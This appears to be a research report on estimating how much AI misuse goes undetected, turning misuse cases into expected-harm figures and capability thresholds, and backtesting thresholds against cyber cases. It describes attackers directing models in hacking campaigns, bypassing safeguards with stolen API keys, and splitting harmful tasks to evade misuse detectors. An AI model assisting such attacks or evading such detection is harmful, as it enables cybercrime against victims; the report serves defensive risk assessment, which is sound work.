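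The developer found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different cases, so its combined detection rate is 44% and it missed 112. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses a formula that gives the number of missed cases directly, by multiplying the cases found only in one source by those found only in the other and dividing by the overlap. Here that is 48 × 28 / 12 = 112.

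An overlap of only 12 makes the estimate rough. *Hepatitis A surveillance* corrects for small samples by adding one to each count before the calculation and subtracting one from the result. For the misuse example, this gives 61 × 41 / 13 − 1, or about 191. The 95% interval runs from about 118 to 265, so the developer might have found anywhere from a third to three-quarters of the cases.

That interval covers only chance error. The method also assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a case found by one is no more or less likely than any other case to be found by the second. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low if being in one source makes a case more likely to be in the other, and too high if it makes the case less likely to be there.

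With AI misuse, the estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high, because careless attackers are easy for everyone to find. If another 300 cases involved people who avoid both channels completely, the developer would still count 60, 40 and 12, and would still estimate 200 when the true number was 500. The estimate covers only people the two channels had some chance of finding, so it may exclude the skilled attackers a High or Critical tier is meant for.

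The way investigators work can also bias the overlap. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that direct referrals between sources can seriously bias the estimate. Suppose that six of the 12 shared cases got onto the classifier list only because an outside partner tipped off the developer, which then ran its classifiers on those accounts. Without the tips, the classifiers would have found 54 cases, with an overlap of six. The estimate becomes 54 × 40 / 6 = 360, so the original 200 was far too low.

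Poor records can have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) warns that a database that keeps only the first one or few sources for each event can make the overlap look too small. If the developer forgot to log the outside source for six of the shared cases, it would calculate 60 × 34 / 6 = 340 instead of the correct 200. Bans can also reduce the overlap, since an account that the developer closes in its first week leaves outsiders little to find. The case record therefore needs to list every channel that found the case, with dates, and whether one channel alerted another.

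According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, researchers cannot directly test whether the sources are independent or whether every case is equally easy to find. They can still reduce the problem. The French review strongly recommends using at least three sources, because the extra one helps show how far the others depend on each other. The Bohol study merged two closely connected official sources before comparing them with church records. At Anthropic, the detection tools and the enforcement team presumably share a lot of information, so an analyst could merge their leads and keep those from intelligence partners and public sources separate.

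The migrant study also shows that missing cases can differ from known ones. It estimates that records capture about 62% to 81% of deaths on the route but only 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, so the missing incidents must have killed fewer people on average. With AI misuse, the missing cases could easily be more harmful on average than the known ones if the most capable attackers are the best at hiding. A developer that multiplied its estimated number of missing cases by the average harm of the cases it found would then underestimate the total harm.

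### Measuring the detection rate with a random sample

A developer can make two channels independent by making one of them a random sample. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out the conditions for doing this in disease testing. The researchers draw the sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that being selected cannot affect who comes forward, and they link each person's results across the two channels. They must be able to reach almost everyone they select, and the test must be accurate.

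For AI misuse, the developer would draw accounts at random at the end of the month. Reviewers would then judge each account without knowing which ones the usual detectors had flagged. If the reviewers find 30 misuse accounts and the detectors had flagged nine of them, the detection rate is about 30%, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 15% to 50%.

Estimating undetected misuse takes many reviews, mainly because misuse is rare. If one account in 5,000 is involved in serious misuse, 10,000 reviews will find about two cases, and finding 30 will take about 150,000 reviews. Some kinds of risky content are much more common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from WildChat, a public collection of chats, that range from 0.05% for self-harm to 5.9% for sexual content. Organised attacks are presumably far rarer than either.

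Social media companies have had to solve a similar problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Pinterest draws a new sample every day, typically of 10,000 to 100,000 items, and a language model labels it at about 5% of the cost of human review.

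Pinterest also samples risky items more often. Its existing safety models give each item a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to be selected. The calculation corrects for this by weighting each selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 items. In production, this raised the proportion of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times without biasing the estimate. At the upper end of that range, a developer estimating misuse might need about 15,000 reviews instead of 150,000.

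That saving would probably be smaller for misuse that the existing detectors miss, which is what a developer most wants to count. Such misuse tends to have a low risk score, so a weighted sample will seldom include it. When it does, one account may represent thousands and greatly change the estimate. Dobi and colleagues saw a similar problem in a simulation, where very strong weighting made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did. A sensible compromise would be to reserve some of the reviews for accounts with low scores.

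False positives are another difficulty with rare events. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless remainder, about half of what it flags is harmless. With misuse at one account in 5,000, the same error rate would produce about five false positives for each real case. People could check every flag by hand, since 150,000 accounts would produce only about 180. Missed cases are harder to deal with. If the labelling model misses the same accounts as the developer's usual detectors, the measured detection rate will be too high. Pinterest therefore sends a random subset of its sample to human reviewers, including items that the model labelled harmless.

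Chats with an AI model are often more private than posts on Pinterest. Williams and colleagues show that large samples are still feasible, but that privacy rules can exclude many conversations. After removing identifying information, they sampled about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the API that other software uses, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file.

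These exclusions suited a study of model behaviour in ordinary chats, but they would badly distort an estimate of cyber misuse. In Guru and colleagues' study, 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent of Codex. Removing account identifiers would also prevent reviewers from connecting conversations that belong to one campaign. A random code for each account could preserve that connection if the link to real identities were kept in a separate system. Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement, never to act against users, which also limits the intrusion. An AI developer would find it hard to follow that rule if a reviewer found a planned attack.

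### Seeded test cases

A seeded test avoids most of the privacy problem because it involves no customers. Staff or contractors act out misuse on test accounts without telling the people who review alerts. The developer then counts how many of these accounts its normal process finds. If it finds 12 of 40, the detection rate for this kind of misuse is about 30%.

Most published figures come from simpler tests, in which researchers run a detector on labelled prompts. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), GPT-4 caught 86.8% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Some specialised detectors caught none of the prompts in critical categories such as malware and hacking. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the ranking of detectors is out of date, but the gap between categories is still a good reason not to use one detection rate for every kind of misuse.

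A detector's score on prompts can also be far higher than the developer's real detection rate. If the GPT-4 figures held for a million accounts, 200 of which were involved in misuse, the detector would flag about 174 of the 200, together with about 15,000 harmless accounts. If investigators had time to check only 3,000 of the flagged accounts, chosen at random, they would find about 34 misuse cases, a detection rate of 17%. Sorting the flags better would raise this rate. To measure the real rate, a seeded test has to include the investigators as well as the software.

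Some attackers also split a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests detectors on about 6,200 labelled transcripts that include this tactic. The best detectors score well by the usual measures, but all of them are poor at identifying where the harm begins in a split-up task. A detector that flagged an attack only after it had finished, too late to prevent any harm, would still count as successful by these measures.

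The main weakness of seeded tests is that someone has to invent the seeds. Skilled people need days or weeks to act out a realistic campaign, and the results will mostly use methods the developer already knows about. Replaying old cases takes less work, but if the developer's classifiers found those cases before, they will probably find them again. Cases that reached the developer only through outside tips make better seeds because its classifiers missed them the first time.

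### Phases for when the numbers are too weak

A developer or regulator sometimes has too little data for any of these estimates. Public-health agencies face this problem early in an epidemic, when testing is patchy and reports arrive late, and they often respond by declaring which phase the epidemic is in. Abraham and colleagues propose six such phases for a type of AI incident.

| Phase | Meaning |
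|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has observed an incident, which may only reflect poor detection |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use, and effective controls are not in place |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have reduced their rate and severity |
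| Rare and mitigated | Controls work well and incidents are infrequent and mild |

Abraham and colleagues first tried to assign the phases by statistical methods, correcting for late reports, the amount of use and media attention. They tested this on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles driven. The press-based AI Incident Database was almost useless as a guide to the official record. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, and the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

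Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend that a panel of experts declare the phase, using the statistics as one input. To show how this could work, they picked out three turning points from press reports: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. Two of these matched important shifts in their analysis of the data. But they chose the turning points themselves, after analysing the official record. A stronger test would give the press reports to independent experts who had not seen that record.

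Their second case, deepfakes, has no official record to compare with. They analysed 296 incidents and estimated the amount of use from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a rough proxy at best. After the corrections, estimated risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the surge in raw counts, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The six-phase rules classify this period as "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues used their judgement to label it "endemic and unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. The choice between those two labels would matter a great deal to a regulator.

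The developer can give a panel reviewing misuse cases the number of accounts and the dates of every change to its detectors. With these, the panel may not need to know the detection rate to tell whether misuse is growing. If detected cases rise from 40 to 70 while the number of accounts stays the same, the panel can ask whether detection could plausibly have improved by a factor of 1.75. If the developer did not change its detectors that year and received no unusual run of outside tips, the panel has good reason to conclude that this kind of misuse is growing, even if nobody knows whether there were 200 cases or 2,000.

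## From graded cases to a capability threshold

To set a capability threshold, a developer has to estimate not only how many attacks people attempt but also how much harm those attempts cause beyond what would have happened without the model. It then has to find the level of capability at which the added harm exceeds an acceptable limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could set the limit and leave companies to set the capability thresholds.

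### Expected harm, one pathway at a time

Risk analysts usually split misuse into pathways, each of which pairs a kind of attacker with a kind of attack. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for every pathway:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

An analyst works out the harm from each pathway twice, once for a world with the model and once for a world without it. The difference is the harm the model adds on that pathway, and the sum of these differences over all pathways is the total added harm.

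Suppose that without the model, criminals make 100 attempts a year on small firms, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $5 million a year. With the model, they make 150 attempts and 8% succeed, at the same cost per success. The expected harm rises to $12 million, so the model adds $7 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $2.5 million, and the higher success rate alone $3 million. The remaining $1.5 million comes from the higher success rate applying to the extra attempts too.

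Most attacks have several stages that all have to work, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each stage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a risk scenario as a chain of events leading from one hazard to a concrete harm. Engineers in other high-risk industries draw such chains as event trees and use fault trees to work out how likely the safety systems along the way are to fail.

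Anterola and colleagues give a criminal group's chance of success at each stage of taking over a company's network: 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for lateral movement, 90% for collecting data, 85% for removing it and 80% for the final damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, so the chance of completing the whole attack is their product, 8.4%. An AI model that raised lateral movement to 80% would increase that chance to 10.3%, whereas one that made data collection certain would increase it only to 9.3%. Attackers therefore gain more from help at a stage where they often fail.

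An attacker can get through some stages by more than one route. If phishing works 40% of the time, exploiting a software flaw works 30% of the time, and the two outcomes are independent, an attacker who can try both has a 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58% chance of getting in.

### What misuse cases can supply

For models already in use, misuse cases can help estimate all three terms of the formula. The number of attempts comes from the count of campaigns, corrected for the detection rate.

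A developer's records may be better than any public data for estimating an attack's chance of success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that attackers mostly reveal their successes and that victims often keep attacks quiet. Public data therefore gives little idea of how often each stage of an attack fails, whereas a developer can sometimes see attackers get stuck.

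Success rates from these records are easy to miscalculate because a ban can interrupt an attack. Suppose 20 crews tried to break into companies and 12 got in. The developer banned five of the 12 before they tried to move through the network, and three of the other seven managed it. The success rate for lateral movement is then 3 in 7, or 43%. Counting the five banned crews as failures would give 3 in 12, or 25%, and would wrongly attribute the effect of the bans to the victims' defences. Even 43% could be too high if the banned crews were clumsier than the rest.

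The average harm per success often depends on a few very large losses. If nine clinics lose $100,000 each and a tenth loses $9.1 million, the average loss is $1 million. A developer that missed the tenth case would put the average at $100,000. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) accept in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that their method probably underestimates total risk when losses follow this pattern, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

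Past cases cannot show how much harm an unreleased model will add. Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and add that existing reports are not necessarily informative about new models. A stronger model may also attract people who have never tried an attack, and they will not appear in any records until the model is released. Estimates of the harm without AI also have to come from other sources, mainly data on attacks from before criminals used these models widely.

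### Updating one estimate by hand

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people use its current model to attempt a serious attack on a factory. It counts only attacks that people could not have attempted without the model, so the baseline harm is zero. Before looking at any cases, the developer expects about two attempts a year but is quite unsure. It expresses this belief as a gamma distribution, a common way to describe uncertainty about a rate, with a shape of 2 and a rate of 1 year. The average is 2 / 1 = 2 attempts a year. This prior carries about as much weight as a year of complete observation in which the developer saw two attempts.

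The developer then detects three attempts in a year. It adds the three attempts to the shape, and it adds the time it was effectively watching to the rate. With a detection rate of 50%, a year of monitoring counts as half a year of complete observation:

- shape = 2 + 3 = 5
- rate = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 years
- new estimate = 5 / 1.5 = 3.33 attempts a year

If the developer assumed perfect detection, the whole year would count and the estimate would be 5 / 2 = 2.5. Both versions assume that attempts occur independently and that the developer is equally likely to detect each one. Murray and colleagues note that this kind of updating is a standard tool in risk modelling.

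Doubling the three detected attempts to six and then updating as if detection were perfect overestimates the rate, at 8 / 2 = 4 attempts a year, because the developer would be treating three attempts it never saw as direct observations.

If 10% of attempts succeed and each success causes $200 million of harm, the expected harm per attempt is $20 million. Expected annual harm is then about $67 million assuming 50% detection and $50 million assuming perfect detection. If the limit is $60 million, whether the model passes depends only on which detection rate is assumed.

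The verdict changes at a detection rate of two-thirds, where the estimate is exactly three attempts a year. The developer therefore only needs to know whether its detection rate is above or below two-thirds, but even this can be difficult. In the earlier capture-recapture example, the developer could not tell, because it might have found anywhere from a third to three-quarters of the cases.

The change of verdict also depends on how sure the developer wants to be. The chance that the true rate is above three attempts a year is about 53% with 50% detection and about 29% with perfect detection, so a developer that wanted to be 90% sure of staying below $60 million would fail the model either way.

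### From test scores to expected harm

To place a threshold, the developer also needs to know how expected harm changes as models improve. The two reports by Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, set out a detailed method for this and apply it to cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on the subject, counts them among the few publications that serve as the field's methodological foundation. (Other papers often cite the cyber report under Barrett's name.)

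The method has six steps. Murray and colleagues chose nine cyber scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and broke each one down into the terms of the expected-harm formula. They used threat intelligence, case studies and expert review to estimate the harm without AI. For example, if 10 ransomware groups each made 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of harm per success, the baseline harm would be about $102 million a year.

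To connect these terms to what a model can do, they then used two hacking benchmarks as key risk indicators, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 tasks, and ranked the tasks by difficulty. Experts answered questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given stage of an attack if it had full access to a model that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their answers, and revised them. Finally, a simulation drew thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a range for total harm.

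This takes a lot of work. For a single scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of ability. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates for the other eight scenarios, playing the roles of five different cybersecurity experts.

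The team compared estimates from simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. The resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. If the human experts were right, the figures for the other eight scenarios may be far too low.

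The results suggest that the best models of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it appeared to fall. Part of this fall looks like an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which pulled the averages down. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

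Publishing numbers still has advantages over describing a risk as "significant", because experts can find the exact term they disagree about and later evidence can prove an estimate wrong. For example, one ransomware scenario implies that each criminal group will carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks, which both encrypt and steal data, once models can complete every task in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for threat-intelligence teams to see. They also warn that a trend will be hard to attribute to one level of ability because models and attacks are changing at the same time.

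Once the developer has estimated the expected harm at several levels of ability, it can place the threshold where that harm first passes the limit. Suppose the factory developer's experts produced the second column of the table below, and the developer's current model can solve task 3 but not task 4. The three detected attempts raise the estimate for task 3 from $40 million to either $50 million or $67 million, and the developer scales the other rows in proportion.

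| Hardest task the model can solve | Before the cases | Three cases, perfect detection | Three cases, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | $10m | $13m | $17m |
| Task 2 | $20m | $25m | $33m |
| Task 3 (current model) | $40m | $50m | $67m |
| Task 4 | $80m | $100m | $133m |
| Task 5 | $200m | $250m | $333m |

With a $60 million limit, the threshold is at task 4 in the second and third columns and at task 3 in the last column. Based on the last column's figures, the current model has already crossed the threshold.

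Only the row for task 3 includes any observed misuse. Scaling the other rows assumes that the experts were wrong by the same proportion about every level of ability. The developer can check this for tasks 1 and 2 if it kept records for its older models, but nobody can check it for tasks 4 and 5 until people are using a model that can solve them.

### A worked estimate for global cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues used public information to attempt the whole calculation for cyberattacks. They began with Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on a survey of British businesses and another of American individuals, both scaled up to the world, and on global spending on cybersecurity. It therefore includes some of the cost of preventing attacks but leaves out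 stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

The FBI's figure for 2024 is far smaller, at $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints. Anterola and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because it includes only losses that people reported. They argue that a threshold based on reported losses would greatly understate the harm.

They divided the $500 billion among ten pathways and estimated how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each if anyone could use it through a public interface. For phishing that steals login details, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20% more with it, a 12% success rate for the extra attempts and $10,000 of harm per success. These assumptions give $19.2 billion of added harm a year. The table combines the ten pathways into five groups.

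| Kind of attack | Harm without AI, per year | Harm the model adds, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing for logins and common malware | $120bn | $26.4bn |
| Email fraud against businesses, and ransomware against small firms | $140bn | $23.3bn |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150bn | $18.0bn |
| Attacks through unknown flaws or suppliers | $60bn | $0.2bn |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole countries | $30bn | Under $0.1bn |
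| **Total** | **$500bn** | **$67.9bn** |

Outside evidence supports the $500 billion total and its wide range, but Anterola and colleagues chose nearly everything else. They adjusted the baseline for the ten pathways until it added up to the total, so the split among the pathways is not a finding. They also did not run the simulations that Murray and colleagues recommend, so the table has single figures without ranges.

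The calculation counts only extra attacks and assumes that AI does not help existing attackers. If AI also raised the success rate of their 80 million phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, they would cause another $16 billion of harm.

Leaving out defenders' use of AI, by contrast, biases the estimate upward. Anterola and colleagues calculated that if defensive AI blocked 75% of the added phishing, malware, fraud and small-firm ransomware, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Defensive AI could also prevent some of the cybercrime that happens anyway, and a 14% cut in that $500 billion baseline would offset the entire increase.

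The $18 billion figure for attacks on large companies uses a 60% success rate from Mythos Preview's results in a simulated attack, but the chain of stages described earlier gives 8.4% for what should be the same quantity. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this sevenfold difference but don't resolve it. Using 8.4% would reduce the figure to about $2.5 billion.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores when a risk consists of many interacting scenarios. Quoting the $67.9 billion total without these assumptions would be a good example of this.

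### The first completed attack as a threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose the 32-step simulated attack that the AI Security Institute used to test Mythos Preview as their main key risk indicator. The attack takes place in The Last Ones, a cyber range, which is a practice network built for testing attacks. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has nine milestones, and a model can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes.

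Anterola and colleagues prefer the range to other tests because it covers a whole attack and no model has reached its maximum score. Cybench, one of the two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues used, no longer qualifies on the second count because the best models solve about 93% of it.

The proposed lowest threshold is completing the full attack at least once within a budget of 100 million tokens. The definition must include the budget because models get further with more tokens, and the improvement had not levelled off at 100 million. In the collected results, no model released before 2026 had finished the attack. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, although both completed about 22 steps on average. Under this threshold, both models would have needed stronger safeguards. In practice, OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at High, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply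 to Mythos Preview.

Anterola and colleagues add a statistical rule to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. The developer must fix the number of trials in advance and calculate an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for the completion rate. A model crosses the threshold if the lower end of the interval is above zero.

Requiring the lower end of the 95% interval to be above zero always gives the same result as requiring at least one completion, so a single lucky run is still enough to meet the threshold. With one completion in n trials, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/n), which is above zero for any number of trials (about 0.25% for ten and 0.025% for 100). With no completions, it is exactly zero.

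The number of trials has much more influence. A model that finishes the attack 5% of the time has a 23% chance of crossing the threshold in five trials, 40% in ten and 92% in 50. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose a small number of trials in advance and still comply with the rule. A common threshold therefore needs to set the same number of trials for everyone.

The rule would be stricter if the lower end had to be above 5%. A model would then need three completions in ten trials, so Mythos Preview would cross the threshold and GPT-5.5 would not. Anterola and colleagues reject this kind of cut-off because somebody would have to defend the chosen figure. But somebody would have to defend the number of trials too, since it also determines how capable a model has to be before it is likely to cross.

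The harm estimate gives little support to this particular threshold. According to a note in the paper's appendix, even a model that never completes the attack would add an estimated $49.9 billion in harm, because most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other common crime. That is about 50 times the $1 billion limit that Anterola and colleagues use for comparison. A developer that accepted both numbers would have to set the threshold well below the first completed attack.

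Anterola and colleagues reply that their threshold does not depend on the dollar figures, and that the first completed attack marks a real change in what models can do. This is a reasonable argument for a capability threshold, but it does not address the indirect route, in which the risk limit determines the capability threshold.

They also propose higher thresholds for finding software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets without human help. By July 2026, a system that coordinated several AI agents had found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They judge that this meets the threshold for finding flaws, at least in open-source software, but not the one for breaking in.

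### Adjusting for who can use the model

The $67.9 billion estimate assumes a public interface. For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm on each pathway by an exposure multiplier, which is the harm under that condition relative to the harm under public access.

| Release condition | Exposure multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8bn |
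| Public interface | 1 | $67.9bn |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3bn |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32bn |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01bn |

The multiplier depends on how many attackers can get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection. It also includes an allowance for leaks. Under vetted access, the multiplier is lowest for unskilled criminals, who would seldom pass an identity check, and about 90 times higher for state attackers, who can pose as legitimate users.

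A developer can use the same method to calculate how much it would need to restrict access. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, exposure would have to fall to 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of its level with public access, and to about 0.74% for a $500 million limit. The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, and use it only as a rough reference.

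The 1.5% target falls as the estimate of cybercrime losses rises. A baseline of $100 billion would allow exposure of up to 7.4%, while $1 trillion would allow only 0.74%. The FBI's figure of $16.6 billion would allow 44%, which the safety filters in the table would nearly achieve on some pathways. How cybercrime losses are counted could therefore determine whether a company needs to vet its users.

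Anterola and colleagues have more confidence in the conclusion that public access exceeds $1 billion, since it holds across the whole range from $100 billion to $1 trillion and under large changes in the assumed number of extra attacks. For the conclusion to fail with everything else unchanged, the model would have to increase phishing attempts by less than 0.3% instead of 20%, with proportionally equal reductions on the other pathways. Neither test accounts for ordinary cybercrime that AI prevents.

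The multipliers are guesses, so the table cannot show that any real vetting scheme meets the 1.5% target. Misuse cases could replace some of the guesswork if the records include the release condition. Suppose a developer offers a model both publicly and to vetted users. After correcting each count for its detection rate, the developer estimates 200 misuse cases among public users and four among vetted users. If the harm per case is the same, vetted users cause 2% as much harm as public users. The true multiplier for a vetted-only release could be higher, because attackers have little reason to seek vetted access while the public version is available.

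### Why the method gave no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues used the same formula for biological weapons, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but they did not arrive at a number. The yearly rate of sophisticated modern attacks is close to zero, nobody has observed how often an attacker would get through every stage, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can make their guesses about biological attacks more consistent, but they have no record of outcomes to test them against, whereas an analyst can correct a bad estimate for cyberattacks by comparing it with breach reports.

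Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of attacks puts an upper limit on their rate. If nobody has carried out a certain kind of mass-casualty attack in 20 years, and everyone would have noticed one, the true rate is probably no more than 3 / 20, or 0.15 a year. But if such an attack would kill a million people, that limit allows anywhere from zero to 150,000 expected deaths a year. The 20 years also mostly predate capable AI models.

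Planning an attack mainly requires information, which a language model can supply, while later stages require materials and practical laboratory skill. Suppose a model raises the chance of planning successfully from 50% to 100%, but the chance of completing all the later stages stays at 1%. The overall chance of success rises from 0.5% to 1%, and more help with planning cannot raise it further.

Anterola and colleagues give two reasons not to rely too heavily on this bottleneck. An attacker may have several ways to complete a physical stage, in which case simply multiplying the stage probabilities understates the chance of success. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may also make the later stages easier.

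The available tests mostly measure the early stages. Scores on written questions about planning have reached their ceiling, and no standard test covers delivery. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the rise toward 2 and the later decline may both be noise.

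Anterola and colleagues could therefore only describe what a threshold would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the threshold if its uplift exceeded a set ratio, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results and came mainly from the physical and practical stages. Nobody has yet published the stage-by-stage estimates this would require.

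## Testing existing thresholds against past cases

A capability threshold is a forecast, so a developer can compare it with what people later did with the model. In a backtest, reviewers take each serious misuse case, find the model's tier at the time, and check whether the description of that tier ruled out what happened. For example, under OpenAI's wording, a model that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target belongs at High, so a lower rating implies that the model can't do this.

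The dental-clinic crew used a model rated below High to write extortion software and search a clinic's network for patient files. The clinic lost $400,000, but the case doesn't contradict OpenAI's wording, because people directed each step and dental clinics are seldom well defended. If another crew used the same model against a hospital group with a full-time security team, and the model broke in, found the records and copied them without a skilled person directing it, the rating would fail the backtest, because a model rated below High isn't supposed to be able to do that.

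### Four explanations for a serious case

When someone does serious harm with the help of a model, a badly placed threshold is only one of the possible reasons.

| Explanation | What reviewers would find |
|---|---|
| The harm needed no uplift | The attackers had done similar damage before they used a model, or could have |
| A safeguard failed | The model was already at High, and the attackers got round the safeguards that High requires |
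| The test missed the ability | The model was below High, but a better test shows that it can do what High describes |
| The threshold is too high | Even a thorough test leaves the model below High, yet attackers used it to do severe harm that was beyond them without it |

Checking uplift first makes sense because the answer can end the review. If the attackers in a case had stolen the data from three hospital networks without AI the year before, the new case is weak evidence that the model made them more capable.

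If a safeguard fails and grave damage follows, the threshold was also wrong unless the model's tier relied on that safeguard. When attackers get around the protections on a High model, the model was in the right tier but its protections failed. Placing a model below High means the developer has judged it safe enough without strong protections. If attackers bypass a weak block on such a model and cause grave damage, that judgement was wrong.

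To tell a bad test from a bad threshold, reviewers have to retest the old model with the attackers' tools, time and budget, which is possible only if the developer has kept the model. A case can also have more than one explanation, since a model can both be rated too low and have a safeguard that doesn't work.

### The November 2025 espionage case

A model's tier is usually listed in its system card, the document in which a developer reports a new model's test results and safety rating. Guru and colleagues state that the espionage group used Claude Code but not which model version it ran on, so readers can't tell which system card to check. This matters less than it might because Anthropic's policy had no settled cyber threshold at the time, so no tier would have included a forecast about cyberattacks that the campaign could contradict.

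A reviewer can still apply OpenAI's wording to this case. The model did most of the work against government and infrastructure targets, which comes close to automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. If a developer using OpenAI's wording had rated this model below High, the campaign would be strong evidence that the rating was too low.

A test could easily have missed the ability. The group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and connected it to standard attack tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking models to other software. A model tested with only a command line and a short time limit may look much less capable. The uplift is harder to judge, because a state-sponsored group may have had enough skilled people to run the campaign by hand, only more slowly.

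Anthropic responded by changing its safeguards. Guru and colleagues report that the company is developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous actions, and that its most capable models now block requests for ransomware development or mass data theft as they arrive. These changes would make sense under any of the four explanations, so they don't show which one Anthropic thinks is right.

### The September 2026 cases

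All but one of the cases in Anthropic's September report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The exception was an illicit distillation case, in which someone used a Fable or Mythos class model to help train another model. Anthropic's product classes are not risk tiers, so this doesn't show that people did all the other harm with lower-tier models. Outsiders cannot look up the tiers either, because the cyber cases don't name model versions.

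The cases can still show which explanations a reviewer with access to the logs would have to rule out.

| Attackers | Evidence of a dangerous ability | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Developed an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw with Claude and used it on at least four sites | The attacker hid behind stolen API keys, so a safeguard failed too |
| Chinese-speaking group | Found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in a lab | One student had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job |
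| ShinyHunters affiliates | Extracted data on about 200 customers of one software provider | The collective was already known for large data thefts |
| Russian espionage group | Stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency | Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group |

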